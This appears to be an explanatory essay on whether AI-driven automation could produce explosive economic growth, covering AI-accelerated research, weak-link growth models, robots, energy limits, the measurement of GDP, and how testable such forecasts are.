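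A single doubling doesn't show that the loop is running, because a very good new tool could also produce one. The parts of the loop are in place, since AI is speeding up the work that produces better AI. But for growth to become explosive, each gain in speed has to lead to a further gain at least as large, even as ideas get harder to find. Aschenbrenner argues that a large enough one-time boost to research could still bring huge advances. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

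Anthropic was also still some way from the starting point of the six-year simulation, in which AI does all software research. METR's interviewees said that AI mainly assists human researchers. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said one of METR's findings was that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

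### From AI research to the whole economy

METR measured test scores, and a model that scores higher adds to GDP only when somebody uses it to make or do something that people pay for. Companies have to find those uses and reorganise their work around them. Much of that work involves lifting, driving, building and nursing, which better software can't do without better robots.

The size of the AI sector matters too, since real GDP growth weights each good by its share of spending. Suppose AI services accounted for 1 per cent of spending and their output grew by 50 per cent a year. They would contribute half a percentage point to growth. If their growth doubled to 100 per cent, they would contribute one point, and an economy that had been growing at 3 per cent would grow at 3.5. To reach 30 per cent, either AI's share of spending has to become very large, or AI has to speed up the production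 of things people already spend most of their money on, such as housing, food and health care. (Whether GDP would register the gains properly is a separate problem.)

The economic loop has started in one part of the economy. In 2021 Davidson listed several objections to explosive growth, one of which was that no part of the economy showed any sign of it. That objection is weaker now, because the world's stock of computing power for AI more than doubles every year. But AI companies can buy chips at that rate partly because the rest of the economy is so much larger than they are. It supplies the investors' money, electricity, construction workers and factories, and none of these is growing at close to 30 per cent a year.

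## Bottlenecks, physical limits and the extrapolation of thirty per cent growth

At 30 per cent annual growth, output doubles about every 2.6 years. It would rise 14-fold in 10 years, 700-fold in 25 years and 250-billion-fold in a century.

World output is now roughly $12,000 a year per person. If it grew by 30 per cent a year for a century and the population stayed the same, each person's annual income would be about 30 times the whole world's output today. That is not credible, so growth of 30 per cent can only be a phase. But growth of 3 per cent would reach the same multiple in just under 900 years, and nobody sees that as a reason to doubt next year's growth. Compounding proves that fast growth must stop at some point, but not whether it stops after three years or thirty.

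Musk's date is ten years away. Growth of 30 per cent a year until then would raise world output to about fourteen times its present level, which is about $170,000 per person, or nearly $700,000 for a family of four. Many families already have that much income and still use money. The calculation assumes that 30 per cent growth begins now. If it began after five more years of ordinary growth, the world economy in 2036 would be a little over four times as large as it is today.

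### Weak links

Growth could also stop long before the numbers become absurd, because slow tasks hold back the fast ones. The simulation in which output becomes infinite within six years left out these weak links. How much they matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. Suppose the price of one task falls by three quarters compared with the rest. If the elasticity is 1, people use four times as much of it, and spending on it stays the same. If the elasticity is one half, they use only twice as much, so spending on it halves. When the elasticity is below 1, every task is a weak link, and even an unlimited amount of one task leaves total output finite.

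When the elasticity is one half, tasks combine like the hours in a job. If a job takes 100 hours and 2 of them go on software, making the software instant cuts the job to 98 hours, so people can finish about 2 per cent more jobs. In general, if a task takes a share s of spending, making it free and unlimited multiplies output by 1/(1 − s). Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American GDP, so the multiplier is about 1.02. If s were 0.9, it would be 10.

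Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the formula for any elasticity σ below 1:

gain = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table shows how many times larger output becomes.

| Share of spending on the tasks that become free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (a rough figure for all cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
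| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

For software, the elasticity hardly matters. It matters a great deal once machines do nearly everything, because it then limits how long a boom can last. If people always have to do the tasks that make up the last 5 per cent of spending, output could rise 20-fold or only 3.6-fold, depending on the elasticity. The first would be enough for 11 years of growth at 30 per cent, and the second for only five. After that, growth would fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks.

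Economists disagree about the right elasticity. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Most of the studies they cite on how easily machines replace workers find values between 0.3 and 0.7, which Jones and Tonetti treat as upper limits because the figures include cases where a machine takes over a whole task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives 0.5 to 0.67 as the usual range in models of AI-driven growth and adopts 0.61. At that value, making 90 per cent of tasks free would multiply output by 37, compared with 2.7 at an elasticity of 0.3.

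Computers are the best evidence that the elasticity is below 1. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, because their price fell faster than their use grew. These figures largely predate the boom in AI data centres, which could raise the share again.

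The formula holds everything else in the economy constant, but if AI did all cognitive work, the people who used to do it could take other jobs. Suppose they doubled the output of the remaining human tasks, which account for another third of spending. With an elasticity of one half, total output would then double instead of rising by half. Retraining that many people would take years, but the gains in the table are too low beyond the short run.

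### What past automation did for growth

Jones and Tonetti also used weak links to explain past growth. They split the growth of productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machine advantage

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus a remainder for other causes. The machine advantage is how much faster machines improve than people. For American private business since 1950, the figures are −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2 per cent a year, with nearly all the growth coming from machines.

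Switching a task from a person to a machine adds nothing at first, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving and the person would not have. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had taken over no more tasks, 87 per cent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Even with extremely good machines, the tasks that people still did would have limited output.

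The weakest part of this calculation is the share of tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti estimated it by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. By ChatGPT's estimates, the share rose from a third in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. If machines took over tasks at half the estimated pace, the machine advantage could be as small as 0.1 points a year, and the accounting would no longer show that automation drove growth, though the logic of the argument would still hold.

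### Two simulations

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. Jones and Tonetti run this loop at two speeds.

In the slow simulation, machines keep the advantage they have had in private business. Growth accelerates but reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant. For the next 75 years, it makes no visible difference whether machines eventually do every task or people keep doing 3 per cent of them.

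In the fast simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, where their advantage is 9.5 points a year. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and is close to 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

These figures come from the March 2026 draft, which carries a warning that the numbers may change. In Charles Jones's May slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), growth in the fast simulation now reaches 13 per cent by 2040, while the figures for the slow simulation have barely changed.

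Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a measure of increasing returns, which Jones and Tonetti approximate as

(p + x/(1 − σ)) / g

Here p is how fast people get better at their tasks, x is the share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the growth of output. Growth explodes if the result is above 1. With p at 0.5 per cent, g at 3 per cent and σ at 0.3, an x of 1.7 per cent gives about 1, which puts the slow simulation right at the threshold, and an x of 4 per cent gives about 2. If σ were 0.5 and everything else stayed the same, the slow simulation's result would be 1.3 and its growth would explode too, though perhaps not for a very long time.

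In the same model, income per person grows at roughly p + x/(1 − σ) if capital's share of income stays steady. With σ at 0.3, growth of 30 per cent a year would require machines to take over about 18 per cent of people's remaining tasks every year, ten times the historical pace. After a decade, people would be doing about 3 per cent of all tasks, down from 19 per cent.

### Will automation keep its old pace?

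A tenfold increase in the pace of automation looks extreme compared with the history of American business, but AI may make that history a poor guide. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that the model's components would have been familiar to an economist ten years ago. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would direct their research at their bottlenecks, because that would be most profitable. Coey also doubts that the parameters describing research will stay the same once AI helps scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments.

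Coey makes a good point about aiming research at bottlenecks, but companies have always had reasons to automate their most expensive tasks, and the historical pace of automation already reflects that. The incentive would grow, though, as more of the economy's income went to the tasks that people still did. Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" to the model as a third kind of input. That would change less than it seems to, because the model already lets machines replace people completely at any task they can do, so the results depend on how soon machines can do each task. He acknowledges that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a model with them.

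Peter McCluskey argues on his blog, Bayesian Investor, that Jones's fast simulation is too slow. He expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, where the simulation has 13 per cent. He thinks weak links will still exist after about 2030 but will mostly no longer be human labour, so the long tail of tasks that only people can do will stop mattering. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that may need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. McCluskey expects that by about 2030 AI will do better than people at any of these tasks that economic growth depends on.

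He is right that data ending between 2017 and 2023 could miss a turning point. But his main evidence is that AI can complete increasingly long tasks on a computer, and he asserts without support that this trend extends to physical work. He thinks nearly all of his disagreement with Jones is about when general-purpose robots will arrive, which makes the dispute easier to settle than most arguments about growth models.

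Charles Jones himself co-wrote a much faster scenario. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the American economy to 2030 and keeps weak links, with an elasticity of one half. In its extreme scenario, AI affects 30 per cent of all tasks by 2030 and more than doubles productivity at them, and growth reaches 15.4 per cent a year. In its modest scenario, AI affects 4 per cent of tasks and growth is 2.4 per cent. The elasticity is the same in both, so weak links don't rule out a few years of very fast growth if AI spreads fast enough.

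Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios. They also leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030. Very little of the growth in the extreme scenario comes from faster research, because physical tasks such as experiments still limit its pace. They consider their estimate of this contribution a lower bound.

### Research in parallel

Bottlenecks in research limit how much it speeds up as AI improves. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) models a laboratory with a fixed budget. If machines account for 20 per cent of its spending, making them 10 per cent better speeds up progress by about 2 per cent. As machines improve at the same tasks, their share of spending falls, so further improvements help less.

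AI speeds up progress much more by taking over additional tasks. Suppose the elasticity is one half and AI does half of a laboratory's tasks at no cost. The laboratory can then move its whole budget to the other half, doubling the effort on each remaining task. Progress would be four times as fast. If AI did 90 per cent of the tasks at no cost, progress would be 100 times as fast.

Even if AI does all the research, progress might still hit a limit. A second identical factory doubles output, but a second research team adds little if it discovers the same thing as the first. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of engineers could do it, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several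 times over.

Trammell sees two main obstacles to running AI research in parallel. Some steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make each one finish sooner. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. Copies of one AI model may be particularly bad at avoiding repetition, because they tend to have the same ideas. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

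Better tools can raise the limit, for example by simulating a production line so that engineers can test many changes at once. If such tools improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, research can accelerate as much as the usual models predict. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If they improve even more slowly, automated research may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

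Nobody knows which of these is right. Trammell says researchers have barely studied the question, and proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time to see when extra agents stop helping. AIs doing research could raise the limit a long way in one jump, since they can start with identical knowledge and share every result immediately. His argument therefore does little to rule out an explosion, but it is a strong reason to distrust precise dates for one, including those from the feedback-loop model of 2026.

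### Robots and factories that copy themselves

Growth of 30 per cent would also need many robots. The economist Ioana Marinescu doubts Musk's timing because robots are still expensive and therefore harder to spread than software. Driverless cars support her doubts. Charles Jones notes that they have not yet replaced most drivers, more than 20 years after a famous driverless-car contest in 2005.

The last doubling of the world's robots took six years, which is growth of about 12 per cent a year, according to *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025). To reach Musk's forecast of a billion humanoid robots within ten years, starting from 100,000, for example, the number would have to double every nine months. New products sometimes grow that fast while they are rare, but the pace is harder to sustain when each doubling needs hundreds of millions of motors.

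In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar think AI could speed up physical production even before robots take over, first by telling human workers what to do and how. They estimate that more productive workers would double output, better-run organisations would triple it and moving more people into manual work would double it again, and they round the result to a tenfold rise. That equals nearly nine years of growth at 30 per cent, and they expect it within a few years. But the three factors are guesses, and the errors multiply. If each factor were 1.5, physical output would rise by a factor of only 3.4.

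Robots would then replace the human workers. Davidson and Hadshar argue that robot factories could copy themselves about once a year with AI doing all cognitive work and no new physical technology. They expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles, since factories usually get cheaper to build with practice. Their last stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines assemble things at a very small scale. They call the work a rough research note.

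Binder (2026) estimates a similar speed by another method in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. He concludes from standard data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. He explains in an interview with Forethought, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, that he used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to work out how fast an economy could copy itself if labour were free. He does not regard scarce raw materials as a hard barrier. He also expects that competition would defeat attempts to hold growth back, and that a fast-growing economy would mostly use cheap, disposable buildings and equipment.

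Ordinary national accounts suggest a slower pace. In Jones and Tonetti's model, capital is worth 2.5 years of output, and 5 per cent of it wears out each year. Suppose machines could work without human help and produced the same output per unit of capital. If the economy invested a fifth of its output, the stock of machines would grow by only 3 per cent a year (0.2/2.5 − 0.05). Investing all of its output would raise that growth to 35 per cent.

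Robots could improve on these figures, because factories could run day and night and wouldn't need to copy the houses and offices that make up much of today's capital. But growth in Binder's economy would still depend on how much people reinvest. If reinvesting all output would double it in a year, reinvesting 30 per cent would raise it by about 30 per cent. Growth is therefore fastest when people consume least, which is hard to reconcile with a forecast of universal abundance within ten years.

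Together, the two estimates make 30 per cent growth plausible after full automation, though not inevitable. They give little indication of when full automation will arrive, and they rest on calculation because no factory has yet copied itself without people. Each copy would also need power. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that Davidson and Hadshar may have underestimated the shortest possible doubling time for a factory that runs on solar panels. The existing panels have to supply the energy to make the new factory and its panels, and greater intelligence can't increase the Sun's output.

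### Energy

The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, which is 6,000 times as much. If energy use rose in step with output, growth of 30 per cent a year would close that gap in about 33 years:

ln(6,000) / ln(1.3) ≈ 33

At 3 per cent growth it would take almost 300 years.

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. If people generated as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, the planet would have to radiate twice as much as it does now, and would warm by roughly 50°C. If energy use grew by 30 per cent a year, it would reach 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight in about 16 years, which would already be enough to warm the planet by more than half a degree. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat than fusion plants or power beamed from space, because they use sunlight that the Earth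 would mostly have absorbed anyway.

Moving industry into space would avoid the heating but wouldn't allow 30 per cent growth for long. At that rate, energy use would match the Sun's output in under 120 years.

None of this rules out 30 per cent growth for the decade in Musk's forecast. Fourteen times today's energy use is 280 terawatts, less than a quarter of 1 per cent of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. Building the supply would be the hard part, because if solar panels average 40 watts per square metre over day and night, they would have to cover seven million square kilometres, almost the area of Australia, to produce that much.

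Output can also grow without using more energy, since a better medicine or film may take no more power to make than a worse one. To keep energy use constant while output grew by 30 per cent a year, the energy used per unit of output would have to fall by 23 per cent a year, or 93 per cent over ten years. In recent decades it has usually fallen by only 1 or 2 per cent a year. At 2 per cent, the 33 years would become 36.

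Computing has come much closer to the efficiency gains that thirty per cent growth would need, because for long periods the energy used by each calculation halved every two or three years. Physical processes have less room to improve. Steelmaking already uses only about three times the minimum energy that chemistry requires, and boiling water takes the same amount of heat whatever the design of the kettle. At thirty per cent growth, a one-off tenfold increase in output per unit of energy would postpone the limit by less than nine years.

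Economic growth could outpace energy use for much longer if people spent most of their money on things that need little energy. But software and films could sustain that growth only if they kept a large share of spending as they became cheaper, and the share spent on computers has mostly fallen. If the same happened to other goods that need little energy, their output could rise a thousandfold while the whole economy grew only as fast as housing, food and transport.

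## What real GDP measures when the goods change

Real GDP growth is an average of goods' growth rates, weighted by spending, because statisticians have no common unit for adding films to houses. Horii (2025) points out in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* that statistical agencies first calculate growth between each pair of neighbouring years, then multiply the results together to get the level of GDP. An economy is "fourteen times as large" when ten or more of these yearly averages, expressed as growth factors, multiply to fourteen.

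Charles Jones's *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* (2002) gives a simple example. People spend half their income on computers and half on oranges every year. Output of computers grows by 10 per cent a year and output of oranges stays the same, so real GDP, as now measured, grows by 5 per cent. Until the 1990s, American statisticians valued every year's output at the prices of one base year. In this example, the old method would count each new computer at its original high price, and measured growth would rise towards 10 per cent even though oranges still took half of all spending. American growth in 1998 was 6.6 per cent by the old method and just under 4 per cent by the current one.

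The weights are a problem when prices change a lot within a year. *Estimating Methods*, a handbook from BEA, the agency that compiles American GDP, gives an example. In the first year people buy 10 apples at 20 cents each and 30 oranges at 10 cents. In the second they buy 20 apples at 25 cents and 20 oranges at 20 cents. Output grows by 20 per cent at the first year's prices but by 5.9 per cent at the second year's. The agency takes the geometric mean of the two growth ratios, 1.2 and 1.059, which gives growth of 12.7 per cent.

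By the same formula, two very different economies can both grow by 30 per cent. Suppose people always spend half their money on computing and half on housing. GDP grows by 30 per cent if the economy produces 30 per cent more of both, or if it produces 69 per cent more computing and no more housing (which is growth of 34.5 per cent at the first year's prices and 25.7 per cent at the second's). After ten years at that rate, GDP is about 14 times as large in either case. People in the first economy have about 14 times as much of both goods, while people in the second have about 190 times as much computing and no more housing.

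### When the number is coherent

The two economies may still be equally good to live in. If people keep spending half their money on computing no matter how much computing they already have, they must value the extra computing enough to make up for the missing houses.

According to *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026), this reasoning works when everyone has the same tastes and those tastes are homothetic, meaning that richer people buy the same mix of goods as poorer people, only more of each. Under these conditions, growth in real consumption exactly matches growth in an index of how well people's wants are met. More real consumption is always better, and the order in which goods become plentiful makes no difference.

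Neither condition is true. Trammell observes that Elon Musk spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than a starving person does. As people get richer, they change what they buy, which changes the weights, so measured growth depends on the path the economy took. For example, plentiful food might lead people to spend a larger share of their money on music, while plentiful music doesn't raise the share they spend on food. Growth in music would then get a larger weight if it came after growth in food than if it came before. Two countries could therefore start and end with the same goods but record different amounts of growth.

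### Food and string quartets

Trammell's main example starts with an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5 per cent a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet. Once there are enough quartets to matter, their supply grows by 1 per cent a year, while food output keeps growing by 5 per cent. A person can get only so much satisfaction from either good in a day.

People are better off, since they have all the food they would have had anyway and music as well. But food becomes so plentiful that another meal is worth very little. The price of food falls faster than its quantity rises, so spending shifts to quartets. When quartets take a quarter of spending, real GDP grows by 4 per cent a year (0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1). When they take nine tenths, it grows by 1.4 per cent, and in the long run growth falls to 1 per cent. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) uses the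 same example to conclude that GDP would eventually be higher, by an arbitrarily large multiple, if nobody ever invented the quartet.

The example also shows that two economies can end up with the same goods but different GDP. Suppose quartets take half of spending on average over fifty years, so that the economy grows by about 3 per cent a year and GDP rises 4.4-fold. The quartets then disappear, which can only lower GDP, and people are left with only food, 11.5 times as much as they started with. If there had never been any quartets, they would have the same amount of food, but GDP would have risen 11.5-fold.

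New goods whose output grows more slowly could hold down measured growth, even if machines could make unlimited amounts of everything on sale today. This resembles the drag from weak links, except that nobody needed the slow-growing good before it existed.

Nathan Rothschild was the richest person in the world in the 1830s, but no quantity of the goods that existed then could have cured the infection that killed him in 1836. About $10 of antibiotics could probably cure it today, according to a passage by Trammell and Jones that Pethokoukis quotes in *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*.

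GDP seems to work well because countries with higher GDP per person are nicer to live in, boom years are better than slumps, and recent decades are better than distant ones. Trammell accepts all of this, but argues that it doesn't tell us how to compare two possible futures with different inventions. Given two possible versions of 2046, he thinks we should often hope for the one with slower growth.

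The argument holds only if new goods grow more slowly than old ones, and many don't. Output of semiconductors, for example, has grown much faster than output of concerts. Trammell gives two reasons a wider range of goods might still slow measured growth: researchers have to divide their effort among more products, and companies may find it hard to expand production of things they have only just learned to make. Both are plausible, but neither is certain under full automation, when the number of AI researchers could grow along with the number of products.

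### Goods that become free one after another

In another of Trammell's models, every good eventually becomes free, yet measured growth never changes. Each good becomes free on its own date. Machines get better and better at making it as that date approaches, and from then on people can have unlimited amounts. Again, any one good can give only limited satisfaction. People take all they want of the free goods and spend their whole budget on those that will become free within a year, because goods that will become free later are still too expensive.

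The table follows a single good as it gets cheaper.

| Years until the good is free | Spending on it, compared with its peak | Growth of its quantity (yearly rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26% | 1,055% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 289% |
| 0.1 | 63% | 434% |
| 0.01 | 13% | 2,171% |

Near the end the quantity grows extremely fast, but by then people spend almost nothing on the good. Its weight in GDP shrinks exactly as fast as its growth rate rises, so multiplying the last two columns gives about the same number in every row. Real GDP therefore grows at a constant 400 per cent a year in the model. That figure depends only on the time scale, so if everything took a hundred times as long, it would be 4 per cent.

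Books work a little like this. *The Canterbury Tales* is free online, but readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. Trammell guesses that a similar pattern helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady. He cites evidence that as important kinds of goods became more plentiful, their share of spending first rose and then fell.

Horii reaches a related result with less extreme assumptions. In his theory, a constant number of new goods appears each year, each good gets cheaper relative to newer ones as it ages, and very old goods take only a limited share of spending. Real GDP can then grow exponentially for ever even though the quantity and quality of each good, and the number of goods, do not. A few centuries of 3 per cent growth therefore need not imply an impossible quantity of anything, which weakens the argument from compounding.

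In the model with free goods, everything people buy today could become free without any growth explosion, so slow measured growth would not prove that the abundance Musk forecasts had failed to arrive. But people in the model still spend their whole budget at every date, however many goods become free. The model therefore matches the version of his forecast in which most goods are free and people still need money for the rest.

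GDP could also explode without what most people mean by abundance, as in the economy with 190 times as much computing and the same number of homes. Trammell gives another example, in which most spending has moved to things whose supply grows slowly, such as beach rentals and historical artefacts. A government could then make GDP explode by banning trade in them. Spending would return to the goods that machines make quickly, but people would be worse off.

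### How fast Trammell thinks growth could be

None of this makes Trammell confident that growth will be slow. He thinks full automation will probably happen, and that if it does, the simple calculation for robots that build robots is a powerful argument for fast growth. He bases a lower bound on how fast robots could copy themselves on octopuses, some of which can multiply about 250,000-fold in a year. That rate would put growth six or seven orders of magnitude above today's, which he calls a natural central case for a fully automated world.

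Growth that fast could not last. If energy use rose in step with output, within a year it would exceed all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. An octopus also needs a lot of food to grow from an egg into an adult, and Trammell acknowledges that his figure assumes enough natural resources. He relies on Davidson and Hadshar's argument that robots could reach something like this speed before resources ran short.

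His range is enormous. Given full automation, he puts the middle half of his probability for peak growth between ten times and a trillion times today's rate. That leaves a one-in-four chance that the peak is less than ten times today's rate. He also gives about a one-in-three chance that a good in fixed supply permanently caps growth before it has risen more than tenfold. His candidates include natural resources, beaches, cleared flight paths for private jets, some aspects of government, and the human touch. Together these give

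1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2

so he thinks it about as likely as not that growth will peak at no more than ten times its present rate, the usual threshold for explosive growth. He expects that regulation and slow adoption could hold growth back for two or three decades even if it later passes that threshold.

These are one economist's guesses, and he says he is better at producing insights than at weighing them. The width of the range is more informative than its middle. After 25 years of 30 per cent growth, people's incomes would exceed today's by more than a middle-class income exceeds bare subsistence, and nobody knows what people that rich would want to buy. If enough of them always wanted more of something machines could make quickly, such as computing or spacecraft, that good would keep a large share of spending and growth would be very fast.

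### Free software and other gaps in the data

GDP also leaves out free software, which is a separate problem from measuring goods that change. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) reports that in May 2025 OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and an estimated 400 million weekly users. Household spending in the national accounts therefore included nothing for more than nine in ten users. Coyle and Poquiz also expect AI to make some output disappear from the statistics. If a chatbot can accurately tell patients whether they need a doctor, there will be fewer paid consultations, and recorded output may fall even though patients are at least as well off.

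Real GDP also misses some improvements in quality. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that the price of AI output of a given quality has been falling by about 94 per cent a year. After adjusting for this, they find that American "AI GDP", their measure of the value created by AI computing, grew by about 2,600 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, while spending on AI computing grew by about 144 per cent. But they calculate that if all of the quality improvement had passed into final goods, it would have added at most 2 percentage points to American growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025. Their quality adjustment is based on benchmark scores, which they warn may not reflect economic value.

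Better data could in principle close all these gaps. Statisticians could ask people what free services are worth to them, count cooking at home as well as in restaurants, and put a price on better weather. But in the example of food and string quartets, every good already has a price and statisticians record every quantity correctly, and measured growth still falls while people become better off.

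Jaravel and Lashkari, in *Measuring growth in consumer welfare with income-dependent preferences*, correct real consumption for the way spending patterns change with income, by valuing people's gains at one constant set of prices. This gives a principled answer when the goods stay broadly the same, but the method is harder to apply when the most valuable goods had no price in the year chosen for comparison. Horii asks whether anyone would agree to live 200 years ago in return for a larger budget, however large. For a person who would refuse any sum, the gain since then is infinite. That is a reasonable way to describe the value of antibiotics, but it is not useful as a growth rate.

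### Other things to measure

Trammell doubts that any single number can replace GDP, and suggests choosing a measure to fit the question. He would track energy to measure how fast humanity is using up the resources of the universe. Energy has a physical unit, so its total doesn't depend on tastes or on the order of inventions. But energy use is a poor guide to how much people get out of that energy. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American computing capacity for AI roughly tripled in 2025 while its electricity bill only doubled, and that the quality of what the chips produced improved faster than either.

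For how well off people are, Trammell and Jones propose using the value people place on staying alive. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to accept a job that kills one more worker in every 10,000, they are valuing a life at $10 million. That sum depends on how good people expect the rest of their lives to be, and on how much an extra dollar is worth to them. Interest rates give an estimate of how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls. Hence the formula:

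growth in lifetime wellbeing = growth in the value of a life + discount rate − interest rate

The discount rate is how much less people care about each later year. In one calculation for the United States from 1940 to 2024, lifetime wellbeing grows by 6.0 + 1 − 4.7, or 2.3 per cent a year, which makes it about seven times as high in 2024 as in 1940. Another series gives a fivefold rise, and the conventional method, which relies on real consumption, gives only a doubling. The wellbeing approach needs no list of goods or price index, so it can still be used when new goods are invented.

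The measure is also very sensitive to its inputs. An error of one percentage point in any of the three numbers changes the result by one point a year. If the right interest rate is 4 points above the rate on short-term government debt, Trammell and Jones find that wellbeing has fallen by more than half since 1940. Even the calculation that gives the sevenfold rise shows a decline of 0.5 per cent a year since 1980. People may also value life more for reasons unrelated to its quality. They may have stopped believing in heaven, for example, as Trammell mentions in *Utility Growth and the VSL*. The measure is good evidence that GDP can miss large gains, but it is far too noisy to show whether AI had transformed living standards by a particular year.

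Direct measures of free access come closest to what Musk is forecasting. *GDP-B* (Collis, Diewert and colleagues, 2025) values free goods such as Facebook through experiments in which people make real choices about what they would give up. A simpler survey could establish which goods are free. For each commonly used good, it would record whether anyone can take as much as they want without paying, queuing or running into a quota. The list of goods would need constant updating, and someone would have to decide whether free bread counts for more than free films. The survey would also have to cover what people still spend money on, because in Trammell's model the number of free goods rises for ever while everyone's budget stays as tight as it was at the start.

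## What would make such forecasts scientific

A survey of free goods could settle whether Musk was right about 2036 only if he had said in advance what results to expect. People use "forecast" for at least five kinds of statement, and different evidence counts against each.

| Kind of statement | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dated prediction | Money won't matter in 2036 | 2036 comes and money still matters |
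| Conditional forecast: what will happen if a named condition holds | If machines can do every task, world output will grow by more than 30 per cent a year | Machines can do every task and output grows more slowly |
| Extrapolated trend | Roodman's curve, on which output becomes infinite in 2047 | Output leaves the curve |
| Result derived in a model | Growth exceeds 30 per cent if people save a fifth of output and an AI worker costs less than $15,000 | A mistake in the algebra |
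| Scenario: a consistent story of one possible future | American growth reaches 15.4 per cent by 2030 | A contradiction in the story, or a step that is impossible |

Conditional forecasts are easy to protect from evidence. Slow growth today doesn't count against a forecast about full automation, because the condition doesn't hold yet. If it ever holds and growth stays slow, a defender can say the automation wasn't really full. So the forecaster has to give a test for full automation that doesn't depend on growth, such as whether a factory can build a copy of itself with nobody in it.

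Data cannot refute correct algebra, only show that the economy differs from the model, perhaps because an AI worker with a body costs far more than $15,000. A scenario with no stated probability is even harder to refute. Korinek and colleagues never said how likely American growth of 15.4 per cent in 2030 was, so growth of 2.4 per cent would not prove them wrong.

People often turn a model's conditional result into a dated prediction without noticing. The prediction also assumes that the economy resembles the model and that the condition will hold by the date. Either assumption could be false, so the prediction is less certain than the algebra. Davidson made this step openly when he multiplied his probability of human-level AI this century by his probability that explosive growth would follow.

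### Popper's argument against predicting history

The philosopher of science Karl Popper thought that nobody could predict the course of history scientifically. His target in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was the belief that history follows laws from which a social science can work out what comes next. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* reproduces the outline of his argument from the preface. In paraphrase:

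1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no scientific theory of historical development on which to base such predictions.
5. So historicists are attempting something impossible.

The claim that knowledge influences history is hard to dispute, and Musk's forecast depends on it, since he expects AI that nobody has built yet to change everything.

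Popper argued that we can't predict future knowledge because we can't anticipate today what we will know only tomorrow. If someone in 1957 had understood how the internet would work, that understanding would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper later published a proof that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. A fast computer might predict what a slower one will conclude, but then the fast computer and its owners already have the result.

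This argument is convincing about the content of discoveries, but people can sometimes forecast how fast discoveries will come, or what effects they will have, without knowing what they will be. Chip makers planned for decades around regular doublings in the number of transistors on a chip, although they didn't know how engineers would achieve the later ones. A doctor in 1900 could have predicted that a drug that killed bacteria without harming the patient would save many people with infected wounds. Economists can similarly ask what cheap AI workers would do to growth without knowing how to build them.

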